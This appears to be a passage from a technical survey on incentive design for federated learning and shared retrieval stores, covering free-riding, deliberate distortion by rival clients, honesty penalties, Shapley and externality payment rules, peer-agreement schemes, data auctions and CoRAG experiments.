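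Their counterexample overstates how much exclusion hurts a firm, because it measures the firm's performance only by the data it receives from others. A firm with its own data would keep some customers. Still, the incentive to form an exclusive group doesn't depend on what kind of data the firms share. The largest contributors to a members-only store might do better by starting a smaller store of their own.

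### Why a rival distorts what it sends

Withholding is a mild way to stay ahead. A firm might also contribute something that makes its rivals' models worse. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, give each of N clients the reward

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} e_j - \lambda_i e_i$$

where e<sub>j</sub> is client j's error and λ<sub>i</sub> is how much client i cares about its own accuracy compared with damaging others'.

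In their simplest game, the clients want to estimate an average, such as the typical price of a product. Each client sends an estimate from its own sample to a server, which averages the estimates and returns the result. A client can add random noise to its estimate before sending it. Since it knows what it added, it can remove the noise's effect from the result, so its own final estimate is no less accurate.

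Suppose each of ten clients has an estimate with an expected squared error of 1. If all are honest, the average has an error of 0.1. If one client adds noise with a variance of 100, the others' error rises to 1.1, and they would have done better alone. They can protect themselves by giving more weight to their own estimates, but even with the best weighting their error is 0.57, while the cheating client's is still 0.1.

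The more noise a client adds, the closer the others get to an error of 1, as if they had never joined. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which every client's distortion is finite. This result depends on the noise being unlimited. In an appendix, they consider clients that can't stray too far from their true estimates. If the variance of the added noise were capped at 1, all ten clients would add that much, but each would still have an error of only 0.18.

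### Penalties and noisier estimates

To make honesty pay, Dorner and colleagues charge each client for the distance between its message m<sub>i</sub> and the average message m̄. The idea is related to peer prediction, which rewards people according to how their reports compare with other people's. The client's net payment is

$$C\lVert m_i - \bar m\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} C\lVert m_j - \bar m\rVert^2$$

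The first part is the client's own penalty, and the second is its share of what the others pay. If one of ten clients adds noise of variance v, each rival's error rises by v/100 and the cheat's expected payment rises by 80Cv/100. A client therefore does better by being honest when C is above 1/80. If all ten are honest, each client's expected net payment is zero, so the server breaks even.

The scheme works only if clients value money and accuracy on the same scale. It could also fail if a large group of clients colluded, because they would shift the average towards their own messages. An honest client whose data is unusual may have to pay a lot, which Dorner and colleagues worry would drive away clients whose data the model most needs.

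In their version without payments, the server punishes clients for suspicious messages by adding noise to the estimate it returns to each client. The noise has variance C times the squared distance between the client's message and the average. This resembles accuracy shaping, except that accuracy shaping reduces accuracy for small contributions.

A client that relies entirely on its own data can ignore this punishment and send its rivals unlimited noise. Earlier versions of the paper missed this problem, which Dorner and colleagues found while using a language model to help translate their results for the proof checker Lean. The corrected theorem assumes a limit on how much weight each client puts on its own estimate. To deter clients that rely more on their own data, the server must give honest clients worse estimates. With ten clients and λ = 1, setting C at 0.025 gives honest clients an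 error of about 0.12 but requires that no client put more than 31% of the weight on its own estimate. Setting C at 1 raises that limit to 92% but increases honest clients' error to 0.55.

Dorner and colleagues extended the version with payments to models trained over many rounds and tested it on two data sets. FeMNIST contains handwritten characters from 3,597 people, each of whom they treated as a client. The other set contains tweets, which a model had to classify by sentiment. In each of 10,650 steps, three clients sent updates. One group, made up of a third of all clients, added noise to its updates. The researchers varied the noise themselves, rather than letting the simulated clients choose their strategies, and calculated which level would have given the highest reward. The reward counted only the damage to the shared model and the penalties.

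| | FeMNIST | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when all clients are honest | 86% | 68% |
| Increase in the model's loss from noise | 0.042 at noise level 9 | 0.079 at noise level 5 |
| Amount that 90% of honest clients stay below, at the highest penalty rate | 0.006 | 0.034 |

Clients gained by adding noise when there were no penalties, but with high enough penalties their best choice was to add almost none. Honest clients on FeMNIST mostly paid little compared with the harm that the scheme prevented, but on Twitter some paid the equivalent of nearly half the damage from noise level 5. Taking the median of the updates instead of the average didn't solve the problem on FeMNIST, because clients could do as much damage by adding more noise.

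### What distortion would look like in a store

The Twitter test involved text, but the clients distorted the numerical updates to the model and not the tweets. A client of a shared retrieval store could distort the documents themselves in several ways:

| Distortion | Example | Effect on other clients | How the group might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld documents | A firm keeps back its best report on a new product | They miss some answers, but their models are no worse than without the firm | Nobody else may know that the report exists |
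| Stale documents | It contributes a price list that it knows is out of date | Their models give old prices | Dates, or newer lists from other firms |
| Misleading documents | It contributes a forecast that it no longer believes, or many accurate reports on a product with a similar name | Their models give wrong answers | Test questions with known answers |

The incentive to distort contributions carries over well from the averaging game to a shared retrieval store. A firm can leave its own bad documents out of its searches, just as a client in the averaging game can subtract its own noise. Joint training makes distortion a little less safe, because the damage could reach the firm through the averaged model. The firm could avoid this by keeping a private model, but it would then lose some of the benefit of training together.

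The penalty is harder to apply to a retrieval store. If an operator penalized passages for their distance from the rest, as measured by the retriever's embeddings, the penalty could fall on the more useful ones. A false report about a product would be close to true reports about the same product, while the only passage that answers an unusual question might be far from everything else. Comparing what several clients' passages imply about the same question would make more sense, although the passage that disagrees could still be right.

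The operator could adapt the version without payments by giving fewer or worse search results to firms it suspects of cheating. This would have the same weakness, because a firm that can manage with its own documents would lose little.

### Clients that need different data

Clients can also harm one another without meaning to. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, study clients such as hospitals whose patients differ. Each wants to estimate an average for its own population, and a group produces a single estimate by averaging its members' estimates in proportion to their sample sizes. If the group has N samples in total and client j has n<sub>j</sub> of them, client j's expected error is

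$$\frac{\mu}{N} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i \ne j} n_i^2 + (N - n_j)^2}{N^2}$$

where μ measures the noise in a single sample and σ² measures how much the clients' true averages differ. A larger group reduces the first term, but the second grows as other clients' data gets more weight. Donahue and Kleinberg work through examples with μ = 10 and σ² = 1. The table gives the errors of clients A, B and C, in that order:

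| Arrangement | 5 samples each | A and B have 5, C has 25 | 25 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alone | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 0.40 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| A and B together | 1.5, 1.5, 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.40 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 |
| B and C together | 2, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 1.72, 0.39 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.7 |
| All together | 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 1.55, 1.55, 0.41 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

As in Li and colleagues' model, clients that all have little data want to work together, and clients that all have plenty want to work alone. In the mixed case, A and B have little data and C has more. C would like to work with one of them, but A and B prefer each other. The only stable arrangement is for A and B to work together and C to work alone.

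A stable arrangement isn't always the best one for the clients as a whole. Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, prove that a stable arrangement's total error, weighted by sample size, is never more than nine times the lowest possible. They also show that the best arrangement can be found by starting with the clients that have the least data and adding larger ones in order until the next would do better alone. In the mixed case this gives the same answer, because C's error would rise from 0.40 to 0.41 if it joined A and B.

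Donahue and Kleinberg find that everyone does best in one large group when each client can choose the best weight for every other client's estimate, instead of all clients sharing a single estimate. Searching a store is closer to this than to averaging, because the retriever chooses different passages for each question, and a client could exclude contributors whose passages rarely help. If retrieval worked perfectly, clients with different needs could all use one store. In practice, the retriever returns some hard negatives, and the same jointly trained retriever and reader still have to suit every client.

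Procaccia and colleagues, whose Alice and Bob example showed how free-riding can waste effort, give every client a learning requirement. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model's error on the client's own cases must be at most ε. Each client wants to meet this requirement with as little effort as possible.

They use three clients to show why such a game may have no equilibrium in which each client contributes a fixed amount. Client 1 can meet its requirement with one labelled case, either its own or client 2's. Client 2 can likewise use its own or client 3's, and client 3 can use its own or client 1's. If client 1 contributes, client 3 doesn't need to. Client 2 then has to contribute, so client 1 can stop. But then client 3 has to start, so client 2 can stop, and the cycle continues. Three firms could get into the same position if each had a few reports that answered the next firm's most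 common questions.

A planner could avoid this by telling each client how much to contribute. Finding the cheapest amounts exactly is computationally hard, so Procaccia and colleagues use a linear programme, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly. It requires the pooled data to rule out every model that would be too inaccurate for some client. If one example from client i has probability p<sub>i</sub> of exposing a particular bad model, the amounts m<sub>i</sub> must satisfy

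$$\sum_i m_i \log\frac{1}{1-p_i} \ge \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

In tests on handwriting data with 5 to 50 candidate models, this method required 1.7 to 4.2 times as many examples as the solution that used the fewest.

The same calculation could help plan a store, with p<sub>i</sub> as the chance that one of client i's passages answers a given type of question. If the chance is 20% for firm A's passages and 2% for firm B's, the store needs 14 passages from A or 149 from B to have a 95% chance of containing an answer. But Procaccia and colleagues assume that more data never hurts. A store could contain the answer and still fail to retrieve it if the 149 passages included enough hard negatives to keep it out of the top k.

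The operator could instead leave contributions as they are and change how much influence each client has. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues, 2026) simulates clients that accept the shared model only if it beats their local model on their own test data. Clients that reject it send no update that round. In the paper's method, FedUCA, each client reports to the server how its accuracy would change with the weight of its update in the average, and what accuracy it needs to stay. The server then looks for weights that satisfy as many clients as possible.

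On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, ordinary federated averaging had an average of 11% of clients taking part, and the shared model's accuracy was 17%. With FedUCA, 53% took part and accuracy was 67%. Much of the difference comes from the start of training, when the averaged models are poor, so clients reject them and the shared model never recovers. When Yashwanth and colleagues made every client take part in the first five rounds, ordinary averaging reached 48% accuracy.

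FedUCA mixes several sets of weights at random, and Yashwanth and colleagues say this keeps more clients. Using five sets instead of one raised participation from 29% to 53%, but accuracy only from 64% to 67%. The theory doesn't really explain the improvement, because the server applies the average of the mixture, and a single set of weights equal to that average would satisfy the same clients.

The operator of a retrieval store could adjust how many of the top k places each contributor's passages can fill, and ask clients how this affects their answers. Nobody appears to have tested this. Like FedUCA, this approach would depend on honest replies, and a firm that wanted to hurt its rivals could ask for more places for its own misleading passages.

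## Rules for payment and access

An operator that wants to reward clients for good passages has to work out what each passage is worth, which depends on what other clients have contributed and what questions the group asks. A report on steel prices is worth little if three other clients have already contributed the same figures, and nothing if the group never asks about steel. The questions are harder for the operator to take into account, because they are part of the private data that the clients want to protect.

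### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The simplest way to allow for overlap is leave-one-out, which compares the value of everyone's data with its value when client i is missing:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

Here N is the set of all clients, and v(S) is the value of a group's data, such as the accuracy of a model trained on it. The Shapley value instead averages what client i adds over every order in which the n clients could have joined:

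$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v\big(S_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i^{\pi}\big) \Big]$$

where S<sub>i</sub><sup>π</sup> is the group of clients that come before i in the order π.

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, give these accuracies as an example for three clients:

| Whose data | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | All |
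|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Client 1 adds 0.60 if it joins first, 0.10 if it joins second and 0.03 if it joins last. Each position occurs in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is about 0.24. Clients 2 and 3 have Shapley values of about 0.29 and 0.34, and the three values add up to 0.88, the whole improvement over an untrained model. The leave-one-out values are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.13, which add up to only 0.24. This total is low because any two clients can do nearly as well as all three.

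The difference between leave-one-out and the Shapley value is clearer when contributions are identical. Suppose two clients hold the same passage, which is worth 6 to the group. Leave-one-out gives both clients zero, since the group would still have the passage if either one left. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) point out in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* that an operator who dropped both clients because of these zeros would lose the passage's full value. The Shapley value gives each client 3, because each comes first in half of the orders in which they could join.

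If one of the clients registers a second identity and contributes the passage again, there are three apparent contributors. Each comes first in a third of the orders and gets 2, so the client with two identities collects 4 and the honest client's share falls from 3 to 2. With nine identities, the dishonest client would get 5.4 and the honest client 0.6. The extra money comes from other clients that hold the same information. A client that is the only holder of a passage gains nothing this way, because its identities divide the same 6 between them. An operator can delete exact copies, but a client could get around this by rewording the passage.

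Calculating exact Shapley values also takes a lot of computation, since the operator needs to know the value of every possible group. For the eight clients in CoRAG, this would require 255 training runs. Witt and colleagues describe several shortcuts, such as sampling orders at random, or rebuilding each group's model from the clients' saved updates instead of retraining it. The operator still needs a set of test questions that all the clients accept as a fair measure.

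### CoRAG's proposed incentives

Muhamed and colleagues suggest three ways to encourage contributions to a shared store, and leave testing them to future work. The first is a payment to each contributor:

$$r_i = \rho \times (\text{relevant} + \gamma \times \text{irrelevant}) \times (\text{number of other contributors})$$

The two counts refer to client i's own passages, and ρ sets the size of the payments. But a passage counts as relevant only if it is relevant to the contributor's own training data. A firm whose reports answer only its own questions can therefore earn the full reward, possibly more than a firm whose reports answer everyone else's. This matters little if all the clients ask similar questions, as in the CoRAG experiments, but would matter to firms with different needs.

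The formula also pays for irrelevant passages, so a firm could earn money by uploading thousands of bread recipes. With γ at 2, as in the earlier example with three clients, a recipe would earn twice as much as a relevant report, because relevant passages have a weight of 1. Contributors lose no money for adding hard negatives. The total payment also grows quickly as clients join. If each client has 10 relevant passages and no irrelevant ones, three clients receive 60ρ in total and eight receive 560ρ. Muhamed and colleagues don't say who would pay.

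Their second proposal is to give clients access to more of the store if they contribute more:

$$\text{access}_i = \min\left(1, \frac{|P_i|}{k \times \text{average } |P_j|}\right)$$

where |P<sub>i</sub>| is the number of passages client i contributes, the average is over all contributors, and k sets how strict the rule is. This is similar to accuracy shaping, which rewards clients for the number of data points they supply. Muhamed and colleagues describe access as depending on quality as well as quantity, but only quantity appears in the formula. Suppose k is 1 and three clients contribute 100 passages each, so that all of them have full access. If one of them pads its contribution to 1,000 passages, the average rises to 400 and the other two can use only a quarter of the store. A firm could do this just to hurt its rivals.

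The third proposal is a reputation score:

$$\text{reputation}_i = \frac{\text{relevant} - \beta \times \text{hard negatives}}{\text{all passages}}$$

Here irrelevant passages count against the contributor, so the same bread recipe would raise a firm's payment but lower its reputation. A firm that contributes a single relevant passage gets a perfect score of 1, while one that contributes 80 relevant passages and 20 irrelevant ones gets 0.8. The score again depends on the contributor's own questions, so client C in the members-only example, whose passages misled A and B, could have a perfect reputation.

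To calculate the payments and reputation scores, the operator would need every client's private questions and answers. Clients could count their own passages instead, but they would have a reason to exaggerate. Only the access rule avoids this problem, because it ignores quality.

### Paying clients for what others gain

A better rule would reward a client for how much its data helps the others. Alkarmi and colleagues compare two payment rules of this kind, in a model of clients that contribute training data. For every pair of clients, a relevance weight w<sub>ij</sub> measures how useful client j's data is to client i. If each client j contributes s<sub>j</sub> units of data, client i's accuracy is

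$$a_i = 1 - D_i^{-b}, \qquad D_i = 1 + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j$$

so D<sub>i</sub> − 1 is the amount of data client i has, counted by its usefulness. A client's own data has a weight of 1. The number b, which is between 0 and 1, sets how quickly accuracy improves, and each unit of data costs its contributor c<sub>i</sub>.

The first rule adds up all the clients' accuracies and splits the total among them according to their Shapley values. Client i, with accuracy a<sub>i</sub> and Shapley value φ<sub>i</sub>, receives φ<sub>i</sub> − a<sub>i</sub>, or pays the difference if this is negative. It therefore ends up with its Shapley value minus the cost of its data.

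The second is the externality rule, which Alkarmi and colleagues adapt from the economics of public goods. An externality is an effect that one person's choice has on other people. The rule pays each client

$$c_i s_i - b\, D_i^{-b-1}\,(D_i - 1)$$

The first term of the payment reimburses the client's costs. The second charges it for all the useful data it has, at a price equal to what one more useful unit would add to its accuracy. To set these payments, each client sends the server a proposed contribution and price for every client. The rules prevent a client from influencing the prices it faces. The method requires each client's data to be useful to at least three clients, including that client.

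Under both rules the payments add up to zero. But they lead clients to contribute different amounts. Suppose three identical clients find all data equally useful, b is 1, and each unit of data costs 0.03:

| Arrangement | Total data | Accuracy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client works alone | 14.3 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Shared data, no payments | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Externality rule | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
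| Shapley payments | 17.7 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

The externality rule maximizes the clients' combined utility. Shapley payments lead them to contribute almost twice as much, which leaves them slightly worse off than free-riding would. They contribute too much because the Shapley value includes orders in which a client joins first, when its data is worth most because there is no other data yet. Clients therefore contribute partly to earn credit for helping small groups that don't exist. Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, if no weight is negative, Shapley payments never produce the best outcome for the clients at an equilibrium where each contributes some but not all of its data. The extra data may still suit an operator that cares mainly about accuracy.

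### When clients would rather leave

If clients have similar data and costs, both rules leave every client at least as well off as it would be alone. This no longer holds for both rules when some clients' data is more widely useful than others'. The externality rule still leaves every client at least as well off if no weight is negative and each client would contribute some but not all of its data, both in the group and alone. Under this rule, a client's utility depends only on how much useful data it ends up with, and in the arrangement that is best for the group, that is at least as much as it would collect alone.

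Shapley payments can drive clients away. Suppose client A's data is useful only to A, but client B's data is useful to both. A's model would have an accuracy of 0.8 with either client's data alone and 0.9 with both. A therefore adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. Because A gets a model with an accuracy of 0.9, it has to pay B the difference of 0.45, although B's data improved the model by only 0.1. A would do much better to stay out. The payment is this high because the Shapley value also credits B for how much its data would have helped if A had no data.

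The operator could make up the difference with an advance payment, but it would have to find the money outside the group.

Alkarmi and colleagues also tested the rules by training digit-recognition models for three clients with 400 images each. When each image cost 0.001, all the clients would have stayed under both rules. At 0.01, some would have left under Shapley payments. Accuracy was slightly higher with Shapley payments, but combined utility was higher with the externality rule. The clients had similar data, so in theory none should have left. The discrepancy may come from noisy estimates of accuracy, or from the simulated clients continually adjusting their contributions.

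The externality rule does less well on reciprocity, which Alkarmi and colleagues measure by dividing each client's accuracy plus payment by its Shapley value and taking the lowest result in the group. Shapley payments score 1.0 by definition. In an example with only positive weights, the externality rule scored 0.801, because one client received 80% of its Shapley value while another received 139%. In an example with one negative weight, it scored 0.678, and the best-treated client received more than three times its Shapley value. Firms might object to such unequal treatment even if they all gained from joining. But reciprocity uses the Shapley value as the standard of fairness, and client A is unlikely to consider its own treatment fair.

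### Charging for harm

A negative weight means that one client's data makes another's model worse. The externality rule responds to this through the quantity

$$T_i = \sum_{k \neq i} w_{ki}\, D_k^{-b-1}$$

which is proportional to what one more unit of client i's data would do to the other clients' combined accuracy. In the arrangement that is best for the group, client i's useful data satisfies

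$$b\, D_i^{-b-1} = c_i - b\,T_i$$

Working alone, the client would collect data until the left-hand side equalled c<sub>i</sub>. If T<sub>i</sub> is negative, the right-hand side is higher than c<sub>i</sub>, so the client ends up with less useful data than it would have alone. Since its utility depends only on its useful data, it prefers to leave. Alkarmi and colleagues also prove that the rule keeps a client if T<sub>i</sub> is zero or positive. The proof assumes that every client contributes some but not all of its data, and that the others' data harms client i no more than its own data helps it.

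They compared the externality rule with Shapley payments in an example with four clients. Three of the clients found one another's data fully useful, and the researchers varied how much the fourth client's data helped or harmed them. Under the externality rule, the fourth client wanted to leave whenever its data harmed the others. Shapley payments gave the same result if the others' data had no effect on the fourth client. If their data harmed it, the Shapley rule compensated it enough to keep it in the group even when its own data did mild harm. If their data helped it, it had to pay, and it stayed only if its own data was useful enough to the others.

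The externality rule therefore comes closer to solving the problem of client C, whose passages made the members-only store collapse. C would leave because it would have to pay for misleading A and B. But the payment depends on C's total effect on the others, so C would stay if its reports badly misled one firm and helped several more. Each pair of clients also has only one weight, which applies to all of a client's data. A firm with ninety useful reports and ten misleading ones might keep contributing them all, although it would be best to remove the ten. Alkarmi and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats all of a client's data as equally useful. They also leave to future work an algorithm that would let clients reach the rule's equilibrium.

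### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

Both payment rules assume that the data is real. An operator with secret test questions could check whether the data helps, but one without them can only compare clients with one another. Dorner and colleagues did this by penalizing clients whose messages were far from the average. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead compares whole data sets, using a method based on a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same source.

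Suppose clients contribute price quotes. To score one client, the operator draws a quote at random from the other clients' data, say £40, and finds that 30% of their remaining quotes are £40 or less. It then uses the client's own submission to estimate that percentage. The client's penalty is the square of the error, so an estimate of 32% gives a penalty of 0.0004. If the client has added invented quotes that push the estimate to 45%, the penalty rises to 0.0225.

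In the basic version of the method, the operator starts with a prior belief about the data and calculates the best possible estimate, assuming the submission is genuine. If the others are honest, a client that submits its real data gets the lowest expected penalty, because altering the data can only make the estimate worse. Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Submitting more real data also lowers the expected penalty by improving the estimate.

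For text, where a prior belief is hard to specify, Clinton and colleagues have a simpler version that takes the percentage directly from the submission, optionally combined with some of the other clients' data. Honesty is then only an approximate equilibrium, but the most a client could gain by lying shrinks as the amount of data grows. A language model turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and the operator compares each number separately and averages the penalties.

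Clinton and colleagues tested this on questions from SQuAD, a reading comprehension data set. When a client with 500 real sentences added 500 fakes that a small language model had written to imitate them, its average penalty rose from 0.0003 to 0.0011. When a client with 2,500 real sentences added 2,500 fakes, the penalty rose from 0.00003 to 0.0005. Three simpler statistical comparisons also gave higher penalties for the fake sentences, but in tests on artificial numerical data, each rewarded at least one kind of fabrication.

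The proof assumes that all clients' data comes from the same source and that only one client considers lying. If most clients submitted the same kind of fake data, an honest client's data would look like the outlier. The method could also penalize the only firm with reports on an unusual product and miss a false figure in an otherwise ordinary report, as could a penalty for distance between passages.

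### Paying clients to agree

Witt and colleagues reward clients for giving the same answers as each other. The server pairs two clients and gives both the same tasks, such as labelling images. On some of the tasks, a client earns 1 if the two give the same label. The server then compares their labels on two different tasks, one from each client, and deducts 1 if those match. The deduction stops clients from earning money by always giving the same label, because such a client would match its partner as often on different tasks as on shared ones and earn nothing on average.

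Suppose there are two equally common labels and each client's model is right 80% of the time. Two honest clients agree on a shared task with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and on two different tasks with probability 0.5. The average reward is therefore 0.18. The next table shows what happens if some of the other clients reverse all their labels:

| Other clients that reverse their labels | Honest client's average reward | Reward for reversing labels |
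|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| 25% | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | −0.09 | 0.09 |

A client earns the most by labelling honestly as long as fewer than half of the others swap the same two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". If more than half do, it earns more by making the same swap. If every client did so, they would all earn as much as if they were honest, and no method that relies only on agreement could detect the swap. An older version of the scheme, correlated agreement, was easier to cheat because it rewarded any consistent relationship between two clients' labels. A single client could reverse all of its labels and still receive the full reward.

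The newer version relies on honest clients agreeing on each label more often than chance, and disagreeing less often than chance. This is usually true if their models are better than guessing. But if one client has trained only on cats and the other only on dogs, each gives the same label every time and both earn nothing. A specialist that is right where most others are wrong loses money for disagreeing.

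Clients can also compare changes to their models by reporting only whether training moved each parameter up or down. Witt and colleagues tried this while training language models on general, financial, medical and programming text. Honest clients earned the most in all four areas. Free-riders earned roughly nothing, and clients that reversed their updates received strongly negative rewards.

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, compare each client with one randomly chosen peer. The server has its own validation data, so this method does have some access to the truth. The idea is to pay clients more when their models perform similarly on that data. The actual payment depends on a limit on how far apart the two models' errors can be, and the server calculates this from how much each client's mix of labels differs from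 a reference mix:

$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i \big| p_k(i) - p_{\text{ref}}(i) \big|$$

If a client's cases are split 90/10 between two labels and the reference mix is 50/50, δ is 0.4. The client can earn more by collecting cases with the rarer label.

Pang and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists if a client's effort has only a limited effect on the others' payoffs. At equilibrium, each client improves its mix of labels until a further improvement would cost more than it earns. In their simulations, a client that made more or less effort than the equilibrium level earned less on average. But the theorem doesn't show that clients will be honest. The server has to know each client's real mix of labels, and a client might misreport it. Paying for similar performance alone would be worse, because two clients with equally bad models would be paid in full.

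Pang and colleagues describe only one protection against collusion, choosing peers at random. This helps if a few clients collude, but if most do, the random peer will probably be one of them. Clients with unusual data earn less by design, so a hospital that specializes in a rare disease would earn less even if the other hospitals lacked its cases.

For a shared store, this is a serious problem with all three methods. The Shapley value is highest for a passage that answers a common question and that nobody else has, but other clients' data can do least to confirm such a passage. Asking clients to judge passages might work better than comparing the passages themselves. The operator could show two clients the same public question and passage, ask each whether the passage contains the answer, and pay them for agreeing, as Witt and colleagues do. They can do this for a passage that neither of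 them contributed. Their agreement could confirm that the passage isn't a hard negative, but they might not know whether its answer is true.

### Auctioning passages

An operator could also let buyers bid for data. In *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Han, Esmaeili and colleagues (2025) consider a seller with a large document collection and several AI companies that want to search it. Each document goes to only one buyer. Han and colleagues argue that this makes leaks easier to trace, and that buyers will pay more for documents their competitors can't use.

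One article can often replace another on the same subject, so the auction treats a document as covered if the buyer owns it or a sufficiently similar one. A buyer's value is the weighted share of the collection that is covered, multiplied by a private number for how much the buyer cares about coverage. The seller already knows which subjects each buyer wants, so the buyer bids only the private number.

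Buyers can exploit a rule that gives each document to whichever buyer gains the most from it. Han and colleagues give an example with three documents in a row, A, B and C, where each is similar to its neighbours, so B alone covers all three. The seller allocates A first, then B, then C. The first buyer's true value is 1, and the others bid 0.75 and 0.5. If the first buyer bids its true value, it wins A, which covers two of the documents. It then has little to gain from B, so the second buyer wins B. If the first buyer bids 0.7 instead, it loses A, wins B and covers all three.

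To prevent this, a higher bid must never lead to less coverage on average. Han and colleagues first use a linear programme to find an allocation that can divide each document between buyers. They then award whole documents at random, with each buyer's share of a document as its chance of receiving it. This gets close to the best allocation but doesn't make honest bidding optimal, so they add "data burning", which sometimes leaves a buyer with nothing. They set the probability of burning so that each buyer's expected coverage is exactly 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of its coverage in the divided allocation. That coverage never falls when the buyer raises its bid, so the seller can set prices that make honest bidding the best choice.

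Using data burning to encourage honesty reduces total value. In tests on 11,314 newsgroup posts, the version without data burning achieved 99% of the highest possible total value, compared with 63% for the version with it. Results on 50,000 images were almost the same.

Exclusive sales would also defeat the purpose of a shared store. The auction has only one seller, so it wouldn't determine how to divide the money among several clients who had supplied the documents.

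### Valuing the documents behind an answer

Ye and Yoganarasimhan do address how to divide money among the people whose documents an AI system uses to write a summary. They calculate a Shapley value for each document. The system writes a summary from every possible group of the documents, and the platform scores how useful each summary is. This requires no new training, because only the documents given to the language model change.

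Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested the method on Amazon reviews of 24 products, with two questions about each. For every question, the system retrieved the eight most relevant reviews. Exact Shapley values require 255 summaries per question, which is feasible in an experiment but not for a service that answers millions of questions. They therefore group similar reviews, calculate a value for each group, and divide it equally among the group's reviews. If the eight reviews fell into four groups, the system would need only 15 summaries. Grouping came closer to the exact values than standard approximations that used the same number of summaries.

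The same study also tested two simpler rules. Dividing the value equally among the eight reviews gave an average error of more than 150% compared with the exact Shapley values. Dividing it according to the retriever's relevance scores gave an error of more than 30%. Using relevance scores rewards repetition, because a second copy of a review scores as well as the first even if it adds nothing to the summary, and it would also reward hard negatives. These errors are measured against the Shapley value, so a group that preferred another standard of fairness would get different figures.

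Grouping similar documents doesn't prevent a client from profiting from duplicate identities. If two clients' passages form a group worth 6, each client gets 3, but a client that adds a reworded copy of its passage gets 4. The operator could divide each group's value by owner instead of by passage, but then it would have to check that no client was registered as two owners. That check is easier with hospitals and registered companies than with AI agents, which anyone can create.

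Valuing documents one answer at a time could also help keep the clients' questions private. Each client could run the calculation on its own questions and tell the operator only how much value came from each contributor. But a client would have a reason to underreport that value if it had to pay for what it used, or if the contributor was a rival. The calculation would also miss any benefit or harm that a passage had already caused through joint training, because it takes the trained model as given.

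## Experiments on how others' passages affect a model

Rewarding clients for helping others, or penalizing them for harm, requires measuring how much one client's passages change another's answers. Muhamed and colleagues' experiments on CoRAG provide the most direct measurements so far. Clients clearly did better when they trained together, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from one another's passages.

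### Training together on the CRAB benchmark

Muhamed and colleagues built a benchmark called CRAB from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. They spread the questions evenly over eight simulated clients, so all the clients need the same kind of information. Each client has 16, 32 or 64 questions with answers for training, and 450 for testing. They measure exact match, the percentage of questions for which the model's answer is identical to the reference answer.

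The model is small, with about 220 million parameters, because clients in joint training have to keep sending the parameters back and forth. It reads the 40 best-scoring passages for each question. In the main comparison, clients that trained jointly searched all of Wikipedia, while a client that trained alone searched only an eighth of it:

| Training questions per client | Exact match, training alone | Exact match, training jointly | Exact match, all data in one place |
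|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22.7 | 30.4 | 30.3 |
| 32 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| 64 | 28.6 | 31.6 | 32.6 |

Clients with less data gained more. Eight clients with 16 questions each did better together than one client with 64 questions did alone. A model of similar size without retrieval scored below 5 in every setting. The scores are slightly inflated because Muhamed and colleagues report the best of ten rounds, as measured on the test questions themselves. They seem to have chosen the best result for local training similarly, so the comparison is probably still fair.

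However, when a client joined, its model learned from eight times as many training questions and it also had eight times as many passages to search, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

### Four ways to fill the stores

A second experiment comes closer. Muhamed and colleagues gave each client 64 training questions and varied the passages that the clients could search during training:

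| Design | What each client searches | Alone | Jointly | Smallest and largest gain for a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REL | Relevant passages for all clients' questions, plus 80% of Wikipedia | 28.1 | 33.0 | 2.9 and 7.6 |
| IRR | 80% of Wikipedia, with all relevant passages removed | 25.9 | 30.4 | 2.0 and 6.2 |
| REL-1 | As in IRR, except that client 8 also has all the relevant passages | 26.6 | 30.9 | 1.4 and 8.4 |
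| SPLIT | Relevant passages for its own questions, plus 10% of Wikipedia | 34.7 | 40.1 | 4.2 and 11.1 |

Here each client seems to have searched the same passages whether it trained alone or jointly. If so, these gains come from averaging the models, not from searching more text. Even when no client had any relevant passages, joint training added 4.5 points. A free-rider that joined the training but gave nothing to the store could therefore gain a good deal. Shutting it out of the training rounds might be a stronger threat than shutting it out of the store.

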